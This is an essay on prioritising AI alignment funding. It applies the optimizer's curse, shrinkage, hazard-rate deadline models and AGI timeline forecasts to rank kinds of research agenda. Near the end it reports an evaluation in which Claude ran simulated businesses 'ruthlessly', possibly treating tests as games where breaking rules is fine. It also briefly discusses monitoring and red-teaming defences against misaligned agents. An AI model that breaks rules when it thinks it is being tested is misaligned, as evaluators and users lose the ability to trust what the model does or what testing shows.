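A funder who picks the best-looking of many proposals will usually overestimate it, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It happens because every estimate contains some error, and the proposals ranked highest tend to be those with errors in their favour.

If three agendas have the same true value and the funder's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. With ten agendas it will be about 1.5 too high, and with thirty about 2.

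The funder overestimates the chosen agenda by less when one agenda really is better than the others, but the overestimate shrinks more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the right figures in their correction. If the three true values are 1 apart, the funder picks the best agenda 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. If they are 2 apart, the funder picks the best agenda 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

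The curse also affects funders who accept many applications. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of its applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. In the extreme case where all the applications were equally good and the fund accepted those that looked best, it would have overestimated them by about one typical error.

The choice may still be sound. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is expecting too much from the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, similarly separates finding the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the best correction depends on the decision maker's goal. A funder with a fixed budget for alignment mainly needs the right ranking, but one deciding whether to spend the money on alignment or something else also needs to know what the best agenda is worth.

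### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its class. The noisier the estimate, the harder the pull:

adjusted value = m + w × (promise − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average value that agendas in the class deliver, τ is the true standard deviation of those values, and σ is the typical error in the promises. The weight w ranges from 0 (the promise is ignored) to 1 (the promise is accepted in full).

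Suppose comparable agendas deliver a value of 1 on average, with a true spread of 1, and the typical error is 2. Then w = 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. An agenda that promises 6 is worth 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, a third of its promise. One that promises 3 is worth 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, almost half. After shrinkage, the first agenda is worth only about 1.4 times as much as the second, whereas dividing both promises by three would have left it worth twice as much.

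The formula works for promises that are noisy but right on average. Promises about alignment research are probably too high on average, so the funder should remove that bias first. If comparable teams typically promised twice what they delivered, the funder should halve a promise of 6 to 3 before applying shrinkage. With the same error as before, shrinkage then reduces the 3 to 1.4.

Within a class, shrinkage changes the ranking only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the agenda that promises 3 extends a tested method, so the typical error in its estimate is only 0.5. The estimate's weight is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the agenda is worth 2.6, more than the one that promises 6.

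The blogger titotal simulated choices of this kind with 30 imaginary charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half the charities had estimates with a small error. The other half had an error twice the spread of the charities' true values, which gives the same weight of 0.2 as in the example. The two groups were equally good on average. A donor who picked the highest raw estimate chose a charity from the uncertain group 93% of the time, usually wrongly. After shrinking the estimates, the donor chose a charity from the small-error group 90% of the time, and chose the right group 75% of the time.

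As titotal points out, the inputs are hard to estimate because a real funder never sees true values. But in this model, w equals the share of the variation in true value that the estimates explain. Open Philanthropy's forecasts explained about 15% of the variation in outcomes, and the cost estimates that Meadows and Marquis studied explained at most 25% of the variation in costs. These figures make a weight of 0.2 look less arbitrary, although neither measures the value of alignment research.

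In some fields, researchers can estimate the weight from their own data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the instructions given to AI models, applies the formula to the gains it had selected as the best. The estimated spread of the true gains was 1.88 percentage points and the average error was 3.05, so the weight was about 0.28. Forecasts of a research agenda's value are presumably much noisier than those gains, which came from test scores, though the true values may also differ more.

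A funder can roughly estimate the weight w by asking two reviewers to score the same proposals without talking to each other. If their errors are unrelated, w for a single reviewer equals the correlation between their scores. But both reviewers read the same optimistic proposals and probably share some mistakes, so the true w is likely to be lower than the correlation.

Shrinkage and the three losses are alternative ways of discounting a promise, and using both counts some failures twice. The class average of 1 already includes agendas that produced nothing and results that nobody used. Multiplying a promise of 6 by the earlier f of about a third also gives 2. Shrinking that 2 with a weight of 0.2 would give 1.2, as if the estimate were still as unreliable as the raw promise. A funder who ranks agendas by the three losses should still shrink the estimate for the top agenda, but with a weight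 based on how accurate such estimates have been.

The charity evaluator GiveWell faces a similar problem with deworming programmes. It multiplies their estimated benefits by 0.13, because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, since this factor already allows for a lucky result.

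### The case for hits

Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Townsend credits Longview with this principle, among others. Sempere suggests that a low success rate may have been a sign that the Long-Term Future Fund was taking the right amount of risk.

If most of the value comes from a few extraordinary grants, shrinkage may lead such funders to reject those grants, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. This worry is reasonable, because the formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). With an average of 1 and a spread of 1, an agenda worth 8 would be seven spreads above the average, which practically never happens. A funder who believed this would attribute any sign of such an agenda to error.

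Now suppose the class is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose 98% of agendas are worth 0.86 and 2% are hits worth 8. The average and spread are both still 1, and the typical error is still 2.

An agenda then promises 6. That is one typical error below the value of a hit, but more than two and a half above the value of an ordinary agenda, so a hit is about 17 times as likely to produce this promise. Ordinary agendas are 49 times as common, however, which makes the odds of a hit about 17 to 49, or a 25% chance. The agenda is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 8, or about 2.7. Repeating the calculation for other promises gives these values:

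| Promise | Value if the class follows a bell curve | Value if 2% of agendas are hits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

A funder who requires a value of at least 3 would reject all four agendas under the bell curve, but would accept the last two if 2% of agendas are hits. Modest promises lose even more of their value when hits are possible than they do under the bell curve.

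Simulations show the same weakness in normal shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested it on simulated experiments whose true effects had heavier tails than the formula assumed. With the heaviest tails, shrinkage gave worse estimates than leaving the results unadjusted.

But the table depends on errors being modest even for the largest promises, which is doubtful. An agenda that promises ten times the average value is probably more speculative than one that promises three times. If its typical error is 6 instead of 2, the expected value of a promise of 10 is only 1.3, because an ordinary agenda could easily promise that much through error. Some promises may also be entirely made up. If one in twenty is made up, with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the expected value of a promise of 10 is about 4.3, even if the rest have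 a typical error of 2.

Hits-based giving works only if hits exist and the funder can either recognise them in advance better than chance or afford so many grants that some will be hits anyway. Open Philanthropy's forecasts are mildly discouraging about the funder's ability to recognise hits, although the true-or-false predictions Prieto analysed could not measure whether staff spotted the rare big successes.

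Sempere's review cannot settle the matter either. It would have put a grant a hundred times as good as expected in the same category as one slightly better than expected. Its sample of 23 grants is also too small. If 2% of grants are hits, the sample had only a 37% chance of including even one, while the 327 later grants would include six or seven on average.

Funders have some reason to expect hits in alignment, since a method that worked on superintelligence would be worth far more than another useful test for current models. But a funder can use "we fund hits" to excuse any record of failure, so they should write down in advance what would count as a hit and how many they expect, say one in fifty grants, and check after a few years.

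### The hiding hand

Hits-based funders expect large successes to be rare, but the economist Albert Hirschman thought pleasant surprises were typical of projects that turned out harder than planned. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve problems once they have started. Because a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, people begin projects they would otherwise have avoided, and their creativity then produces unforeseen benefits that make up for the extra cost. If he was right, a funder who lowers f because a team has been naive about the difficulty may reject good projects.

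Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested his hiding hand idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. Costs averaged 1.39 times the estimate and benefits 0.9 times. If the hiding hand were typical, benefits would have exceeded their estimates by more than costs did. Rail projects did worse on benefits, with only 66% of the expected passengers.

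Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures for 327 of the projects. In only 22% of these did benefits exceed their estimate by more than costs did, as Hirschman would have predicted. The German light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten, for instance, cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits were 158% higher than planned. A funder can't count on such a result, even though examples are easy to find.

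The 78% seems to include every project that fails Hirschman's test, so some of those projects may have cost only slightly more than planned and had nearly all the expected users. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured benefits by use in the first year, which could understate the benefits of projects that start slowly. They reply that, where records exist, projects with a poor first year tend to have poor later years too.

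Lavagnon Ika got very different results from a survey of World Bank supervisors, who rated 161 projects from memory. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg reports that Ika found only 3% of projects combined unexpected difficulty with disappointing benefits, while the hiding hand was about four times as common. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects too kindly, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success, so random answers would have made 57% of projects look successful. The scale problem seems too small to explain the 3%. But even Ika's figures put the hiding hand at only about 12% of projects, so it was not typical.

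Infrastructure is an imperfect guide to f for research. A project has to open before anyone can count its users, so an average benefit of 0.9 leaves out projects that produced nothing. The estimate for a research agenda should therefore normally be lower. But a railway can carry only so many passengers, while a research result can prove useful in ways nobody planned, as sparse autoencoders did at Google DeepMind.

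Supporters of infrastructure projects also often appeal to wider benefits of this kind. Flyvbjerg cites a review by transport expert Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits typically add 10 to 20% where they exist, and seldom make an otherwise unjustified project worthwhile. Raising an f of 0.33 by a fifth gives 0.40, which would change few decisions. If a team expects unplanned discoveries to add much more than 20%, the funder can ask it to list every useful thing its earlier projects produced by accident, and to say how many projects that took.

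## Combining delay, payoff and an uncertain deadline

A funder who has estimated k from comparable projects, and f from what those projects delivered, still needs to estimate the probability that the result will arrive before the deadline. A formula combines these three quantities. The figures for agendas A and B below are illustrative, as is every example that starts with "suppose".

### The formula

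Suppose an agenda promises a result worth V in T years. If it takes k times as long and delivers a fraction f, the funder gets f × V after kT years, provided that the deadline has not passed by then. S(kT) is the chance that it has not, so the agenda's expected value is

value = f × V × S(kT)

The simplest form of S assumes a constant hazard rate. This means that if the deadline has not come yet, it is as likely to arrive next month as it was to arrive this month. With a hazard rate of h per year, the chance that it arrives on any one day is about h/365. Getting through t years means getting through 365t such days, which has a probability of about (1 − h/365)^(365t). Cutting the time into ever smaller pieces turns this into

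S(t) = e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. If h is 0.2, the chance that the deadline has not passed is 82% after one year, 37% after five years and 5% after fifteen. The average wait is 1/h, or five years, but there is an even chance that the deadline arrives within three and a half.

In this formula, the hazard rate h and the delay factor k appear only multiplied together, so doubling the delay factor hurts an agenda as much as doubling the hazard rate. A funder who follows every new AI forecast but accepts a team's own completion date is updating the hazard rate and ignoring the delay factor.

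### Agendas A and B

Agenda A promises a value of 1 in half a year, and agenda B promises a value of 5 in five years. Both take three times as long as promised and deliver a third of the promised value. The hazard rate is 0.2.

| Illustrative value | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| As promised | 1 × e^(−0.1) = 0.90 | 5 × e^(−1) = 1.84 |
| With the payoff cut only (f = 1/3) | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| With the delay only (k = 3) | 1 × e^(−0.3) = 0.74 | 5 × e^(−3) = 0.25 |
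| With both | 0.25 | 0.08 |

If both go as promised, B is worth twice as much as A. Dividing both payoffs by three leaves B still worth twice as much. Applying the same delay factor to both hurts B more, because it adds ten years to B and only one to A. A loses 18% of its value and B loses 86%, so A ends up worth three times as much as B.

B is still better if h × k is below 0.36, which is ln 5 (the logarithm of the ratio of the promised values) divided by 4.5 (the difference between the promised times). At a hazard rate of 0.2, B is better if k is below about 1.8. B would be better at the average k for Marshall and Meckling's weapon systems (1.5), but A would be better at the k for the slowest of them (2.5). If k is 3, B is better only if the hazard rate is below 0.12, which means an average wait of more than eight years until the deadline. The funder can therefore choose between A and B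 without knowing h or k precisely, unless their product is close to 0.36.

The comparison also depends on both agendas' payoffs being cut by the same proportion. If B is more speculative, its f is probably lower, which makes B look even worse.

Delay also costs money. Suppose each team costs $1 million a year and the funder pays until the work is done. If B goes as promised, it delivers 0.37 of value per million dollars. If it takes three times as long, it costs $15 million and delivers about 0.006 per million. That is 66 times less, because its value falls by a factor of 22 and its cost triples. A's value per million falls from 1.8 to 0.16, a factor of 11. Cost triples for both agendas, so it doesn't affect how they rank against each other, but it may make both of them worse than something else the funder could buy.

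The loss is smaller if the funder stops paying once the deadline has passed. B's team would then receive its $1 million a year for 4.75 years on average, compared with 3.2 years if it kept to its schedule, so the expected cost would rise by half instead of tripling. But somebody has to notice that the deadline has passed, which may not be obvious at the time.

### When the delay is uncertain

Nobody will know in advance that the delay factor k is exactly 3. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 5, which still averages 3. B then has a 37% chance of beating the deadline if it runs to schedule and less than 1% if it takes 25 years. The average is 19%, almost four times the 5% chance B has when k is known to be 3. B is now worth 0.31 and A still about 0.25, so B is ahead again.

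B gains because the survival curve is steep at first and almost flat later. When k rises from 3 to 5, B loses at most the 5% chance it had at k = 3, but when k falls from 3 to 1, its chance rises by 32 percentage points. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. A funder who puts the average k into the formula therefore undervalues any agenda whose delay is uncertain, and usually undervalues long agendas most.

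But 98% of B's value now comes from the case where it finishes on time. A funder who backs B on this basis is assuming that a very ambitious team has an even chance of finishing on time, and the records of past projects give little support for that.

A fairer test uses all ten example projects, including the three that never finished. Averaging over them gives A a 58% chance of arriving in time and B a 14% chance. Multiplying by the promised values of 1 and 5 gives A 0.58 and B 0.68 before the payoff cut, so B is slightly ahead. With only the median delay factor of 2.25, A is well ahead, by 0.80 to 0.53. The choice between a short agenda and a long one can therefore depend on whether the funder uses one delay factor or all of them.

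### Value that arrives along the way

The formula also assumes that an agenda delivers everything on its last day. If B produces partial results throughout, each of them only has to beat the deadline on its own date. With a hazard rate of 0.2, a result that arrives after one year has an 82% chance of being in time, while one that arrives in the fifteenth year has about 5%. If the value accrues evenly over the whole period, the share that B keeps on average is

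share kept = (1 − e^(−hkT)) / (hkT)

For B, hkT is 0.2 × 3 × 5 = 3, so the share is (1 − 0.05)/3, or 0.32, compared with 0.05 if everything comes at the end. Even after the payoff cut, B is then worth 0.53, about twice as much as A.

Further delay also does much less harm when value accrues gradually. If B took thirty years instead of fifteen, it would keep 17% of its value if that value accrued evenly, but only 0.25% if it all came at the end.

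Real agendas probably fall between these extremes. If B's output starts at zero and grows steadily over the fifteen years, B keeps 18% of its value and is worth 0.30 after the payoff cut, still slightly more than A. If instead some of B's value accrues evenly and the rest comes at the end, the even share must be about 37% for B to match A.

A list of yearly publications doesn't show that an agenda produces value gradually, because each paper may be useful only as a step towards the next. The funder should ask what each output would be worth if the deadline arrived the day after it appeared.

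### Work that more people cannot speed up

Money can shorten some delays by paying for more people, but it does little for serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the difference with a simple model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. In principle, 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to expect 1,800 people to need ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.

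The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces. Different people can work on all four at once, but each piece takes 25 years however many people work on it, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, the plan has one year of slack, and a k of just 1.04 on the serial part uses it up. Soares used the model to argue against researchers who defend work that speeds up AI capabilities on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. In this example, bringing AGI two years closer makes the plan fail even if the same work also completes all 900 years of the parallel research.

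The loss is total because the model uses a known date for AGI. With an unknown date and a constant hazard rate of 0.2, an agenda that had to finish two years sooner would lose about a third of its value. That is still a large loss, and research that brings the deadline forward imposes it on every other agenda the funder supports.

Soares also doubts that leading alignment researchers speed one another up much, because each newcomer with a strong idea tends to start a new direction. Funding more directions would not bring the first success any closer if every direction took 30 years, but it can if their lengths vary. Suppose three independent teams each pursue a version of B, and each team's k is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The chance that at least one finishes before the deadline is 0.32, compared with 0.19 for a single team. Adding more teams cannot raise the chance above 0.37, because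 even a team that keeps to its schedule needs five years.

It is debatable how much alignment research is serial. Soares was thinking of theoretical work that needs new concepts. He compared it with general relativity, which he thinks somebody had to work out over years of concentrated thought. Observing how existing AI models behave is easier to divide among many people. Critics of the serial model reply that rough, practical methods may be enough to align AI at about human level, which could then help align its successors. If they are right, much of the 25-year chain need not be complete before AGI arrives. AI that can do some of the thinking could also shorten the chain, which extra staff cannot do.

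### Hazard rates from published forecasts

A forecast that gives a probability p of some event within t years implies a constant hazard rate of

h = −ln(1 − p) / t

On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported. The start of 2028 was 1.1 years away, so h is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95 a year, nearly five times the rate in the A and B example.

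Other recent forecasts give lower rates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis gave no probability, so a funder has to supply one.

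| Forecast | Chance and date | Implied h |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | 0.95 |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.38–0.92 |
| Hassabis: AGI | Two to three years, read as an even chance | 0.23–0.35 |
| Hassabis: AGI | Three years, read as a 90% chance | 0.77 |

These rates can change quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, which raises the implied h from about 0.18 to 0.31. A grant that looked good in January could have looked poor by April, even if the research had not changed.

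A funder can also check forecasters' records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen, which is a k of 1 to 3. If the same k applies to Legg's forecast, 65% before 2028 becomes 65% within 1.1 to 3.3 years, and h could be as low as 0.32.

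With h at 0.95 and k at 3, A is worth 0.08 and B about one millionth. B's figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it applies a forecast about the next 13 months to the next fifteen years. If powerful AI has not arrived by 2028, that will be evidence that it is harder to build than Legg thought, and the hazard rate should fall.

Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that powerful AI is very close, with an h of 3, and a one-third chance that it is far away, with an h of 0.05. The chance that it arrives before 2028 is then 66%, almost the same as Legg's. But B now has a 16% chance of beating the deadline, nearly all of it from the case in which AI is far away. That makes B worth 0.26, while A is worth only 0.11. The same published forecast can therefore support either agenda, so a funder considering long agendas should ask forecasters about 2035 and 2045 as well as 2028.

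### Why the arrival of AGI need not be the deadline

All these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, but a particular result may stop being useful at a different time. The deadline can come later than AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes a possible period when people can use human-level AI that they control, before anyone builds superintelligence. Research on aligning superintelligence could still be useful then, and AI workers could help finish it. Forethought expects little time for this work if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and more if full automation comes later, because AI progress after that point would probably be slower.

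Suppose h is 0.95 and results remain useful for just one year after AGI arrives. Agenda A takes eighteen months, so it will finish in time if AGI does not arrive in the first six months. The extra year raises its chance of being in time from 24% to 62%.

The deadline can also come before AGI. A method that has to shape a model's training must be ready before that training starts, with enough time for the model's developer to test it and build it in. A funder should subtract that time from the forecast date.

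Different results can have different deadlines even if everyone agrees when AGI will arrive. A test that auditors run on a finished model can arrive later than a new training method for that model and still be useful. If a funder uses the same hazard rate for every agenda, some of the differences it finds between them will be errors.

### Moving the deadline

A constant hazard rate assumes the deadline arrives at random, but AI companies and governments partly decide when it comes. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in which Dario Amodei announced the delay. Its main aims were to protect the model's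 weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

Anthropic's delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

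Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks is short compared with the usual delays in research and development.

| Project | Finished late by | Share of the delay that six weeks would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Honours theses (Buehler and colleagues) | 22 days on average | All of it |
| Anthropic's inventory for extreme security | 138 days | 30% |
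| Agenda A with k = 3 (illustrative) | 1 year | 12% |
| Weapon systems (Marshall and Meckling) | 2 years on average | 6% |
| Agenda B with k = 3 (illustrative) | 10 years | 1% |

For work that has to be ready when this model's pretraining starts, the deadline is now six weeks later. Suppose a team had promised a better way of filtering the training data in four weeks, just in time for the original start. The team now has ten weeks, so the work can take two and a half times as long as promised and still be on time.

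The deadline for research on much more powerful systems moved far less, because Anthropic's other research continued during the pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Waiting periods may do more. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay exceeds a single waiting period because the wait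 applies to every new model. But the delay stays fairly small, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Postponing the deadline by d years multiplies an agenda's chance of finishing in time by e^(hd), if the agenda takes longer than d years.

| Shift in the deadline | Gain if h = 0.2 | Gain if h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 37 days | 2% | 10% |
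| 126 days | 7% | 39% |
| 1 year | 22% | 159% |

Moving the deadline later helps most when the hazard rate is high, so the people who expect AGI soonest have the most to gain from even a short slowdown. But the gain is a percentage of the agenda's previous value, so if B is worth one millionth, an extra year makes it worth less than three millionths.

Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that Anthropic gave up much by pausing. One commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. A third said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the move could help alignment agendas more than the pause itself, because it would speed up alignment work while slowing the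 capabilities progress that work has to keep up with.

People disagree about how far the deadline can be moved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

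According to Amodei, American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States slowed down, it could therefore gain about a year before losing that lead. That would cover A's delay but only a tenth of B's.

### How much timelines should affect the choice of research

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued that forecasts of when AGI will arrive should rarely affect what people in the field work on. He estimated that building the best current idea into a system, testing it and deploying it takes about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 100. For recruiting and training new researchers, he put the relevant period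 at about five years.

The 18-month figure already includes a delay factor. Wentworth thought the real time was probably under six months and raised it to 18 because of the planning fallacy, which implies a k of at least 3.

The comparison of agendas A and B partly supports him. With a k of 3, B is better whenever the average wait for the deadline is longer than about eight years, so B is the better choice whether that wait is 10, 30 or 100 years. But eight years is much longer than 18 months, because the threshold depends on how long the ambitious agenda takes, and B takes fifteen years.

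One commenter objected that some strategies, such as working out what it means for something to be an agent, produce results only after a long time, while others bring small gains quickly. Wentworth replied that the most valuable theoretical work solves problems that block many approaches at once, so each solution also helps with nearer-term methods. In terms of the formula, he expects good theory to deliver its value as the work proceeds. If it does, a funder has much less reason to avoid it when the deadline may be close.

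Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, pointed out that the date of AGI is also evidence about its design. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble current models, and interpretability methods developed for them should still apply. If it comes decades later, those methods might fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought people should study that question directly instead of forecasting dates. For a funder, a later AGI date can lower f even while it raises the chance that the work finishes in time.

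When Wentworth wrote, most forecasters were very confident that AGI would not arrive within 18 months. The range from Lifland and colleagues now implies a 43–75% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive within 18 months. By Wentworth's rule, timelines now matter, and the field should put a good deal of effort into building and testing the best ideas it already has.

Where money does the most good depends on how likely each AGI timeline is and on how much difference extra effort would make if that timeline came true, which Forethought calls leverage. Forethought compares timelines in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Many people argue that effort has the most leverage in the 2027 case, because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of AI takeover is higher.

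Longer timelines have advantages too. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and researchers would have more time to learn what works. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two of the note's contributors estimated this separately, and both put it highest if full automation came in 2035, at 29% and 54% above their figures for 2027. Very early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while late automation gives authoritarian governments more influence.

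By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may be able to achieve the larger cut and should concentrate on short timelines. Funders probably cannot, because new organisations and researchers take time to absorb large sums, so Forethought suggests that funders aim for scenarios closer to 2035.

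The contributors call many of the inputs to their estimates "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The note dates from January 2026, before this year's forecasts moved much closer, and it deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is. Suppose a funder gives the 2027 scenario a 65% chance and the 2035 scenario 25%. Each dollar would then have to reduce the risk 1.7 to 2 times as much in the 2035 scenario to be worth saving for it. That is possible if early money would mostly go to hurried projects, but the funder would need some evidence of this.

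Delay also changes which of these scenarios an agenda can help with. Suppose full automation is the deadline and both agendas start now. If A took its promised half-year, it would be ready for the 2027 scenario, but with a k of 3 it finishes in mid-2028 and helps only in the later two. B finishes at the end of 2041 instead of 2031, so it helps only if automation takes until 2045.

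## Which kinds of agenda stay worth funding

The promises of agendas A and B were invented, but the same test works on real kinds of research. I apply it at hazard rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95 a year, assuming each kind takes three times as long as promised and delivers a third of the promised value. At the lowest rate, the deadline is ten years away on average. The highest is the rate that Legg's forecast implies.

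Most agendas deliver some of their value along the way and the rest at the end. If a share p accrues evenly and the remainder arrives on the last day, the two earlier formulas combine into

value = V/3 × [p × (1 − e^(−3hT)) / (3hT) + (1 − p) × e^(−3hT)]

| Kind of agenda | Promised value (V) | Promised time in years (T) | Share along the way (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
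| Monitoring tools that read a model's internal activity | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| AI that does alignment research | 10 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Full reverse-engineering of neural networks | 10 | 7.5 | 20% |
| Mathematical theory of agents and learning | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Formal guarantees of safe behaviour | 10 | 13.5 | 20% |

The times are based on proponents' statements, where there are any. The values and shares are guesses, and a funder who disagrees can replace them with their own. The last four kinds all aim to solve a large part of the alignment problem, so each gets a promised value of 10, and they differ only in timing and partial results.

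| Kind of agenda | On schedule and in full, h = 0.2 | Discounted, h = 0.1 | Discounted, h = 0.2 | Discounted, h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does alignment research | 6.43 | 1.73 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Monitoring tools | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Full reverse-engineering | 2.82 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Formal guarantees | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
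| Mathematical theory | 1.65 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Theory and formal guarantees rank in the last two places at every hazard rate, and monitoring tools always rank second or third. Automated research ranks first at the two lower rates but third at the highest. As the hazard rate rises, evaluations move from fourth to first and reverse-engineering falls from second to fourth. The gaps between reverse-engineering and monitoring at 0.1 and between evaluations and monitoring at 0.95 are too small to be meaningful.

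### Evaluations and monitoring tools

An evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, often in a situation that gives it an incentive to misbehave. Andon Labs, for instance, has AI models run simulated businesses. It found Anthropic's Claude "ruthless" while OpenAI's GPT followed the rules, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The 0.6 years in the table is the 224 days that Anthropic allowed for its alignment goal, which included assessing each major new model.

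Many teams can write tests at the same time, and each test is usable as soon as it is ready. But tests only help if developers or governments act on the results.

An evaluation that finds no problems is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British programme on mathematical guarantees, Dalrymple (2024) points out that evaluators can try only a finite set of prompts. Even if they find no problem, a user may still find one with a prompt nobody tried, or by building the model into a larger program.

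Even a bad result can be hard to interpret. David Dalrymple told the podcast that Claude plays ruthlessly because it learned in training that tests are games in which breaking the rules is fine. If so, the simulation may reveal little about how Claude would run a real business.

Evaluations rank only fourth when the deadline is likely to be late. Their supporters could reply that a convincing demonstration may delay the deadline. Suppose a demonstration has a 5% chance of persuading governments to slow AI development by a year, though few will have that good a chance. At a hazard rate of 0.2, an extra year raises the value of any work more than a year from completion by 22%, so the expected gain is 1.1%. If all such work in the field is worth 100 units, the demonstration adds 1.1 units, about four times its own score of 0.27.

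The promised year for monitoring tools is the midpoint of the 6 to 18 months within which Anthropic's interpretability team now wants its work to help. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4.6, are a current example of these tools. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog combines such tools with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and monitoring after release. According to the plan, these defences could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly letting misaligned agents cause severe harm, "even without further breakthroughs". The claim covers agents at about the level of human experts, so monitoring gets a promised value of 2 here rather than 10.

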